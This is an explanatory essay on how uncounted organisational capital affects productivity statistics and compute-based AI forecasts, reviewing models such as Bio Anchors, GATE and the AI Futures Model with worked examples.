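# Unmeasured intangible capital and compute-based AI forecasts

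## Intangible capital, and what a compute-based forecast predicts

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, research results, data, work processes, and skills that are valuable mainly within one firm. Its role in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed. Many forecasts of when AI will transform the economy extrapolate trends in the computing power used to train it or in its test scores. Economists object that a new technology yields returns only after firms have reorganised their work around it. They argue that this reorganisation is itself a slow and costly investment, which such forecasts leave out and official statistics mostly fail to record.

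An invented example shows the kind of spending they have in mind. An insurer pays $1 million for a multi-year licence to an AI system that reads damage claims, then spends another $3 million on putting it to use. Of that, $1 million goes to a consultancy that redesigns how claims move through the office. The other $2 million is the value of the time the insurer's own staff spend cleaning up old claim files, deciding which claims the system may settle alone and learning how to check the rest.

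Real firms report problems of this sort, but there is less evidence on what they cost. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 company deployments of AI for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In 77% of them, the hardest challenges were change management, data quality and process redesign, according to *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*, a summary by the software vendor MCPBundles. The sample includes only successful deployments, and the percentage measures where managers struggled, not what firms spent, so it doesn't support a ratio of three dollars to one.

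### Investment and expense

A firm's spending is investment if it buys something that stays useful for more than a year, such as a building or a machine, and a current expense if it buys something the firm uses up as it operates, such as electricity. National accounts, the statistics from which governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP), make the same distinction. Investment counts towards GDP. When one firm buys another's services and uses them up, statisticians call the purchase intermediate consumption and subtract it to avoid counting the same output twice.

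In the insurer's case, the accounts record the $1 million licence as investment in software. They treat the consultants' fee as intermediate consumption, which GDP excludes. They record the $2 million of staff time as wages but count no output from it, as if the same people had settled fewer claims that year. If statisticians had treated all three as investment, GDP would have been $3 million higher.

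*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) defines organisational capital as what a firm accumulates by designing and setting up its way of producing, including procedures, coordination between teams and relations with suppliers. There is a good case for counting spending on it as investment, because the firm spends the money in one year and benefits for many, which is the usual test of an investment. The national accounts nevertheless treat much of this spending as a current expense. Statisticians have reasons to be cautious. Nobody sells a reorganised claims department separately from the insurer, so it has no market price, and nobody knows how fast it loses value.

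US statisticians have counted software as investment since 1999 and research and development since 2013, and the latest revision of the international rules adds data. Process redesign, staff training and most other organisational capital are still not counted. AI has no category of its own, and Bontadini and colleagues explain that it falls within the existing ones for software, computing equipment and data. A cloud subscription usually counts as a current purchase, so if the insurer had rented its system by the month, the accounts might have shown no investment at all.

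Economists expect these uncounted costs to be especially large for a general purpose technology, meaning one that people use widely, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, hold that AI meets all three conditions. The costs then distort the usual yardstick of technical progress, total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that measured capital and labour do not explain:

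growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1.5%, and capital earns a third of income. Capital and labour then contribute one percentage point each, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. Because this figure is a remainder, any output or input that statisticians miss distorts it. A wave of uncounted investment first pushes it below its true value and later above it (the "J-curve" of the title).

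### Three things a forecast can be about

A compute-based forecast treats computing power as the main driver of progress in AI. The forecaster extends the trend in the computation used for training and multiplies it by the efficiency of the algorithms, which also improves over time, to get "effective compute". The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute AI would need to do a given share of human work, and finds the year in which the trend reaches that amount. A benchmark-trend forecast instead extends the trend in AI performance directly, using measures such as scores on a fixed set of problems or the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

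The date that either method yields may refer to one of three things. The first is *tested capability*, when an AI system matches the decisions of experienced adjusters on a thousand archived claims. The second is *usable capability*, when an ordinary insurer could use such a system on its own untidy files, under its own legal duties, at a price worth paying. The third is *measurable economic change*, which would appear as higher output per worker among insurers and eventually in GDP. Even careful surveys can blur these distinctions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. But they also counted a capability as achieved only if AI does the job as cheaply and reliably as people do, which is a stricter condition than passing a test and comes close to usable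 capability.

The objection that compute-based forecasts overlook intangible capital is weak when the forecasts predict how models perform on tests. Whether a model can read an insurance claim depends on how its developers trained it, not on the state of the insurer's claims department. A different objection is that organisational capital could still matter indirectly, since AI companies have work processes of their own and pay for computing power partly with revenue from customers.

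Unmeasured intangible capital is a bigger problem for forecasts of usable capability. The people who make a test have already gathered the files and decided what counts as a right answer, but the insurer has to do both for itself. A forecaster who finds that AI can do 30% of tasks, and concludes that firms could hand over 30% of their tasks, is assuming that firms have finished this preparation. The forecast date will be too early unless AI does the preparation as well.

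With economic change the omission becomes easy to state exactly. Bontadini and colleagues model the firms that use AI with an equation of this form (the letters are simplified):

Y = A × F(K, M, L, Z)

Y is output, A total factor productivity, K AI capital, M all other capital, L labour, and Z the organisational capital that has to accompany AI. F is the function that relates these inputs to output. A compute-based forecast supplies a path for K. Deriving Y directly from that path assumes, in effect, that every firm already has the Z it needs or can get it immediately at no cost. If firms build Z slowly, output rises later than the forecast date. Published figures would lag further, because while firms are building Z, the accounts record the spending but not the capital it creates. This gap in the accounts also means that sceptics cannot treat a few years of flat productivity statistics as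 proof that firms are getting nothing out of AI.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen predictions published between March 2023 and September 2025, with the extra annual growth that each attributes to AI. Six of them show the range: those from Daron Acemoglu of MIT; the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania; the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel; the bank Goldman Sachs; the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh; and the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's model, GATE, is compute-based, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, present it as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners.

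| Forecast | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Assumption about firms taking up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Firms find it profitable to automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | 40–50% of workers use AI by the end of the first decade |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Gains may lag, as electricity's did by about 30 years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | A boom starts when about half of businesses have adopted, some 20 years after a breakthrough |
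| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | None listed |
| Epoch AI (GATE), 2025 | 30 | None listed |

The figures in the middle column are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity and Goldman's is for output per worker, while the last two are total growth rates, which include growth that would have happened without AI. A model's output also doesn't always match its maker's opinion. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

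The pattern on the right is what critics of compute-based forecasting would expect. All four low forecasts include some statement about adoption, and Cunningham lists none for the two high ones. In Korinek and Suh's model, complexity is measured in compute, and machines can take over a task once its complexity falls below an exponentially growing index.

Adoption does not explain the whole gap, though. Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with 20% of US tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average labour cost savings of 27%, total factor productivity would be at most 0.71% higher after ten years. If every US firm adopted AI for every task, raising the 4.6% to 100%, the same arithmetic would still give only about 1.4 points a year. The formula is too crude for changes that large, but most of the distance to 18 or 30 must still come from assuming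 either that machines become a substitute for scarce labour, so that output can grow as fast as firms can build more machines, or that AI speeds up invention.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even that baseline would be substantial, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years, though 16.6% would multiply it by ten. They expect automation to be slow across the economy, and they doubt that people will keep spending heavily on what machines make cheap or that there will be enough buyers for the extra output. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) quotes three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, with growth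 of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, and notes for comparison that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s.

Researchers disagree about why the two camps' forecasts differ. Cunningham argues that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics": forecasters differ over what AI will be able to do, and much less over how quickly firms would adopt a given system. If so, adding organisational capital to the models would close little of the gap. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by asking people to forecast the economy under the same scenarios of AI progress. Economists and AI experts gave the same median forecast for US growth around 2030, 2.5% a year. For the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the median was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. Most of the spread in economists' forecasts came from different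 views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason.

Both findings can be right, because Cunningham compares authors who made very different assumptions about AI, whereas Karger and colleagues held the AI fixed, though only as of 2030. If a respondent expects much better AI in 2040, that would show up in the 2050 figures as a different view of economics, so the 2050 result is weaker evidence than the 2030 one.

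Debate has done little to bring the camps together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a sceptic of explosive growth, recounts a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 forecasters of proven accuracy and 80 AI experts. Asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, the median forecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. The organisers paid participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other side's answers. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' had not changed. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise their opponents' case to the opponents' satisfaction, but this did not shift the forecasts.

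The essay explains this by arguing that the arguments are weak evidence. A growth model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for instance, produces growth beyond 20% under some assumptions and business as usual under others, so readers keep their existing beliefs. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the divide to the Jones and Tonetti paper's emphasis on weak links, tasks that hold back total output because other tasks cannot substitute for them. Both sides have also been repeating arguments about slow diffusion since at least 2023. Forecasters who rely on compute have presumably heard that firms adapt slowly and decided that it will not matter much this time. Measuring how long adaptation takes, and whether AI shortens it, would test that judgement better than more debate.

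## How the forecasting models turn compute into automated work

Some forecasters who rely on compute have written their judgement about slow adaptation into their models, and others have left the subject out. Four models show how the practice developed: Bio Anchors (2020), the Full Takeoff Model (2023), GATE (2025) and the AI Futures Model (December 2025, with updates through 2026). All four start from the effective compute that goes into training the largest AI model of the day. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it as a product:

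effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per dollar measures how much computation chips provide for their price, and "software" refers to how efficiently training methods use that computation. Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) estimates that a dollar of AI chips performs about 10^18 FLOP in a year. A developer that buys $1 billion of chips and trains one model on them for a year therefore gets about 10^27 FLOP. If new algorithms reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation, the same chips provide about 10^28 FLOP of effective compute.

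The software factor is intangible capital, because it consists of research results and training methods. Unlike most organisational capital, it can be measured, by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. Forecasters also model it as an asset that companies build by investing. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. GATE has a similar equation, in which 30% of chips fail each year but algorithmic efficiency never decays. Neither model has an equation for the organisational capital of the firms that use AI.

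A weakness of this measure is that "the same level of performance" depends on the test. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model, wrote in August 2026 that the idea of a single training compute number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much computation would be enough to train such a system, so Cotra estimated a wide probability distribution from biological comparisons. These included the computation a human brain performs while growing up (about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years) and the far larger amount evolution might have needed to produce the brain. Cotra then extended the trends in the three factors: FLOP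 per dollar and software efficiency would each double every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would grow quickly to about $200 billion and slowly after that. The forecast date is the year in which a developer can afford the required training run.

In Davidson's comparison, this method dates the training of transformative AI to 2043 if it takes 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 2050 if it takes 10^36, and 2062 if it takes 10^39. The calculation leaves out data, staff and work processes at the firms that would use the AI. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, but the method estimates only when it would be trained.

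The largest known error in Bio Anchors concerned algorithms, a different kind of intangible capital, and it made the forecast too late. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. But both had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates make algorithms 3.7 and 243 times as efficient, respectively. Alexander traces Cotra's figure mainly to a single paper on image recognition. Forecasters got this intangible badly wrong even though they had a measure of it, which is some reason for caution about intangibles that nobody measures.

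Cotra has since revised in the same direction, reporting in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that software engineering forecasts made that January already looked much too conservative in early March.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson used Cotra's distribution of training requirements and added a simulated economy in which early AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that takes place in the brain.

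The FLOP gap is the factor by which effective compute has to grow to get from the first point to the second. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for this estimate is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train its language model GPT-3 as to train GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Data on brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude.

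Davidson's definition of tasks that AI can "readily" perform partly accounts for organisational capital. A task qualifies if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary engineering and workflow adjustments, and if they could finish within a year by making this one of their priorities. The definition therefore excludes tasks for which adapting to AI would cost more than it returned. It also excludes the work of a claims department that needs five years to clean up its files and retrain its adjusters, however well the AI reads claims.

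The condition about priorities makes the definition weaker than it first appears, because the definition describes what firms could do. Davidson separates the necessary lag, which the definition limits to one year, from the actual lag, which may be much longer if managers have other priorities. The model's dates are based on the necessary lag.

Reorganisation costs can also narrow Davidson's estimate of the FLOP gap. Davidson cites 2018 work by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in few of them, and that firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit. If partial automation is that awkward, firms will get little from AI until it can do nearly the whole job. The capability needed to automate 20% of tasks would then be close to the capability needed for 100%, so the gap would be narrower. A narrower gap makes the transition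 faster once it starts. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a narrower gap also delays full automation, because there is less partly capable AI beforehand to speed up research.

In Davidson's model, rising human investment alone would take about 12 years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. The time falls to about five years when AI does part of the research on software and hardware and the extra output pays for larger training runs. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median time was three years. The median date at which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the corresponding date from Bio Anchors.

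AI starts work in the simulated economy as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half and do twice as much of each. Output then at least doubles, and can rise up to eightfold if AI labour is plentiful. World output doubles every 21 years when full automation is ten years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson warns that these growth rates are very probably too high, because the model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it.

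The report lists this missing lag among its main limitations. It also mentions that the model has no input for data or training environments, and that skilled people move to new work without delay in the model. Longer lags would postpone early AI's contribution, and therefore full automation. Davidson expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, where no customers have to be won over. To account for the delays and for unmodelled work in building AI, such as gathering data, Davidson lengthens the transition by roughly 30%.

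This adjustment raises the median only from 2.9 to 3 years, because Davidson also gives more weight to a sudden jump in capability that would close the gap in under a year. The slow scenarios change more, with the 80th percentile rising from 7.6 to 10 years and the 90th from 12.5 to 20. These figures all describe what AI could do. Davidson expects its actual impact to spread more slowly than its capability, though AI well beyond human ability might remove the delays itself, and much of the impact would then arrive at about the same time. The 30% is a judgement, and Davidson does not estimate lags from the history of earlier technologies.

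### GATE

GATE puts similar ideas into a standard growth model. An imaginary planner, who wants to maximise people's consumption over time, decides each year how much of world output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. Epoch AI's equation for the share of tasks that AI can automate, f, depends on effective compute, C, and three other numbers. T is the compute at which AI can do everything, Δ is the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the share already automated at the start. With logarithms to base 10:

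- if C is at most T / 10^Δ, then f = f₀
- if C lies between T / 10^Δ and T, then f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) / Δ
- if C is greater than T, then f = 1

Suppose full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and AI has automated 5% of tasks at the start. Nothing changes until effective compute reaches 10^32. At 10^34 it has covered two of the four orders of magnitude, so AI can do half of the remaining 95%:

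f = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2/4 = 0.525

The model makes 52.5% of tasks available for automation once someone trains a system with 10^34 FLOP. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, which is Davidson's average rate without help from AI, the share rises from 5% to 52.5% in four years, or nearly 12 percentage points of the world's work each year. Acemoglu, by comparison, expects firms to automate 4.6% of tasks in a decade.

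In GATE's output equation, the tasks that people still do by hand act as weak links that limit total output. Even so, with Epoch AI's default values, ample computing power and no extra physical capital, raising the automated share of tasks from 5% to 52.5% roughly triples world output. If the AI were equally capable but firms had reorganised for only a fifth of the newly automatable tasks, the automated share would be 14.5% and output would rise by about 19%.

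Nothing in GATE represents that fifth. The quantities it tracks over time are the labour force, physical capital, chips, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, the largest training run and total effective compute. In the model, once AI can do a task, the only cost of using it is the computation.

GATE includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of building something quickly, only for chips and physical capital. For physical capital the extra cost is a × (new capital)² / (2 × existing capital), where a is one year by default. An economy with $100 of machines that adds $20 in a year therefore pays $22. The extra cost rises more steeply for chips, because chip factories take about two years to build. Epoch AI based its figure for physical capital partly on studies of British data, and those estimates may include some of the disruption firms suffer when they install machines. But GATE includes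 no adjustment cost for handing a task over to AI.

The model can treat workers in two extreme ways. By default, people whose tasks AI has taken over move immediately and without cost to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task for life and produces no more of anything else when AI takes it over. In the example above, this means output doubles instead of tripling. The alternative does not delay automation, since firms still hand over 52.5% of tasks on the day the technology can do them, so it does not represent slow reorganisation well.

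Epoch AI says the missing data could make the automation dates too optimistic. It also lists regulation and the time and cost of retraining workers as limitations, but not the reorganisation of firms. Some omissions have the opposite effect, such as progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth further.

Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the historical 3% a year during automation. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI considers unrealistic. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of how the process might work. Cunningham nevertheless lists a specific growth rate of 30% for GATE, which is the kind of reading Epoch AI discourages.

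### The calibration problem

The models leave out organisational capital, so they miss deployment lags and show economic effects too early. The same omission makes them show AI capabilities arriving too late. To start a simulation, a forecaster needs to know how much work AI can do today, and Davidson and Epoch AI infer this partly from how much people spend on AI.

In 2023 Davidson noted that estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would have added about $500 billion a year to world output, so AI presumably could not yet readily automate 1%. Davidson therefore filtered the 10,000 simulations, replacing any random draw which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This reduced the median FLOP gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, because the filter rejected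 draws that combined a wide gap with a low requirement for full automation, which implied that AI could already automate many tasks.

Epoch AI sets the starting share f₀ so that the model reproduces the share of world output spent on computing. Computing spending rose from nothing to about 0.1% of output by the 2000s, which implies that computers had automated about 10% of tasks. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the net effect of automation on the content of work was about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

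Both inferences assume that firms buy roughly as much AI as its capability justifies. If firms hold back because they have not yet reorganised, they will spend less than that. For example, an insurer with untidy claim files buys little AI even if AI could read the claims well. A forecaster who judges the AI by the insurer's budget will underestimate it, and so will expect future capabilities to arrive later than they will.

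Suppose AI will be able to do half of all office work in 2030, but firms will need eight years to reorganise for it, so the economic effect arrives in 2038. A forecaster misled by low spending expects the capability in 2032, allows one year for deployment and predicts the economic effect in 2033. The two errors combine to put the economic effect five years too early, even though the capability date is two years too late. Correcting only the capability date would move the economic forecast to 2031, seven years too early.

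The calibration error in GATE looks modest. If the true starting share in the earlier example were 15% rather than 5%, AI would reach half of all tasks at about 10^33.65 FLOP instead of 10^33.9, a difference of about six months at Davidson's average speed. The date of full automation would hardly move, because it depends mostly on T, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's work.

Davidson's filter is more vulnerable to this error because it rejects whole scenarios. Discarding scenarios with wide gaps makes the forecast date of full automation later and the transition shorter. The size of the error depends on how fast the usable value of AI grows. If that value rises tenfold a year and firms run one year behind, current revenue reflects only a tenth of it, so a 1% cut-off would reject scenarios in which AI could do 10% of the work.

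However, low spending on AI may mean either that firms have not reorganised or that AI doesn't work well enough for them. Spending can also overstate how much work AI has automated. Companies that build data centres ahead of demand raise global spending on computing before AI has automated anything, and GATE itself predicts heavy investment of this sort. Estimating how much AI could do in a firm that was ready for it therefore requires direct evidence from firms that have reorganised, not just revenue and investment figures.

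### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described a takeover of AI research by AI during 2027, forecasts a narrower set of events. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
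- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model takes the future number of researchers and the future supply of compute as given. AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up research and raises software efficiency, so effective compute grows faster. In a second phase, after the Automated Coder milestone, AI also gets better at choosing what to investigate. The model doesn't include the wider economy, so it cannot overstate how quickly insurers or hospitals change. "Top-Expert-Dominating" describes what the AI can do, and offices could still be fully staffed when such an AI is first built.

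The model includes organisational capital inside the AI companies by implication, because a company that would rather fire its engineers than give up AI must already have arranged its work around AI. Since August 2026, the authors have also specified that their dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown. One author, Eli Lifland, adds some time to his forecast to account for data, because the model implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

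The dates have moved several times in a year, mostly earlier:

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: median late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | First version, which relied on time horizons |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons grew faster than expected, and Kokotajlo lowered the level required |
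| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | New estimates from coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic |

The last two rows concern a stricter milestone than the first two, so the dates have moved further than the table suggests. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the assumed length of the tasks an Automated Coder would need to complete at an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

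By August the authors had become uncomfortable with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the milestone needs, and each author now combines all three using their own weights.

The forecasters prefer the method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, they assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

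The forecast date is sensitive to the present uplift, so the calibration problem applies here too. Kokotajlo regards an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting there would move the date to spring 2030. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would give autumn 2027. If engineers are still learning how to work with AI, their present speed-up understates what the AI could contribute, and the forecast date is too late. If employees overestimate their own gains, that would make the date too early.

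The revenue method makes the forecast depend partly on customers. The authors observe that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. They extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They note that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers. It must also depend on customers' organisational capital. If customers are slow to reorganise, each gain in capability brings in less revenue, and the method will date the Automated Coder too late unless the authors lower the revenue they expect at that point. If customers who held back earlier are now catching up, revenue will grow faster than capability and the method will date it too early. The authors partly guard against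 this second error by assuming that revenue growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year, from tenfold at Anthropic in recent years.

All three methods gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo found this reassuring because each used separately guessed inputs, though the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. In a fourth check, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

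The November revision relied on a different kind of evidence. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. The forecasters all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

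Several simpler extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds that if nobody slows down, it would be surprising but not shocking to have nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

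METR had published a much simpler alternative in February. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow ever faster, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa built a version with eight parameters for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its core is one equation:

yearly gain in software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

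L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency and f is the share of AI research that AI has automated. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much human labour. That is twice as much at 50% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%.

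Kwa meant these assumptions to be conservative, and the model leaves out any separate skill at choosing research directions. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is still 2032. The result depends most on β and on how much extra compute it takes to automate more tasks. Like the AI Futures Model, the model does not represent the wider economy. It does not use time horizons, but it needs an estimate of current automation, which Kwa set at 25–50% for January 2026, mostly from educated guesses.

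METR's November estimate makes that range look low. In Kwa's equation, AI multiplies the pace of progress by (1 / (1 − f))^α. If α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, a multiplier of 1.7 requires f to be about 88%. Either automation at Anthropic rose very quickly during 2026, or the January figure understated it. The equation can't be used to tell which, because it has no separate term for how well a company has organised its research around the AI it already has.

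## How unmeasured investment distorts productivity figures

Official productivity statistics, like the forecasting models, leave out most organisational capital. The effect puzzled economists long before AI. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms were buying more and more computers while productivity growth slowed, which economists call the Solow paradox.

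Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the paradox as one case of the J-curve, in which uncounted investment makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later. On a graph, the error dips and then rises like a J. The name comes from a similar curve in trade, where a fall in the value of a country's currency tends to worsen its trade balance before improving it.

### Two errors with opposite signs

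Ordinary growth accounting assumes that output (Y) depends on capital (K), labour (L) and total factor productivity (A):

Y = A × F(K, L)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add hidden capital to both sides of the equation:

Y + I = A* × F*(K, U, L)

I is the value of this year's uncounted investment, U is the stock of uncounted capital left from earlier years, and A* is true total factor productivity. Firms in this economy produce both the output that statisticians record and new hidden assets, and they use hidden assets as well as machines and workers to do it. Rewriting the equation in growth rates and subtracting the contributions of K and L gives the productivity figure that statisticians would publish:

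measured growth = true growth × (Y + I)/Y − (I/Y) × growth of I + s × growth of U

Here s is the income from hidden capital as a fraction of measured output. Statisticians in effect deduct any increase in hidden investment from productivity growth because, for example, people redesigning a claims department are not settling claims. They also count whatever the hidden stock adds to output as productivity growth, because they don't know the stock exists.

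Rearranging gives the gap between the published figure and the truth. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be hidden investment's share of everything the economy produces, I/(Y + I):

measured growth − true growth = η × (measured growth − growth of I) + (1 − η) × s × growth of U

The term starting with η is the error from uncounted output. It is negative whenever hidden investment grows faster than measured productivity, and larger when hidden investment makes up more of the economy. The term starting with (1 − η) is the error from uncounted input, which is positive whenever the hidden stock is growing. The weights are η and 1 − η because statisticians observe only the fraction 1 − η of total output.

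The gap follows a J shape because firms have to build the hidden assets before they can use them, so investment jumps while the stock is still close to zero. The algebra alone does not imply this shape.

### A worked example

A hypothetical economy produces 100 with fixed capital and labour, and its true productivity grows by 2% a year. In year 1 it produces 102, but 3 of that is redesigned work processes that nobody counts. In year 2 productivity growth alone would raise output from 102 to 104.04. The redesigned processes add another 0.6, a 20% return on the 3 spent on them. Firms spend 1 more on redesign that year and every year after, and the processes keep earning 20% without wearing out.

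| Year | Total output | Uncounted redesign | Measured output | Measured growth | True productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 102 | 3 | 99 | −1.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 104.64 | 1 | 103.64 | 4.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 106.92 | 1 | 105.92 | 2.2% | 2% |
| 4 | 109.24 | 1 | 108.24 | 2.2% | 2% |

Because capital and labour are constant, measured total factor productivity grows at the same rate as measured output. This growth rate is 3 percentage points too low in year 1 and 2.7 points too high in year 2.

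The formula gives the same answer. Going into year 2, η is 3/102, or 2.9%. Hidden investment then falls by two thirds, so the error from uncounted output is 0.029 × (4.7% + 66.7%), or about 2.1 points. The hidden stock adds 0.6 to measured output of 99, which accounts for the remaining 0.6 points. Most of the rebound therefore happens because firms return to ordinary work after a year of heavy redesign, not because the new processes work well.

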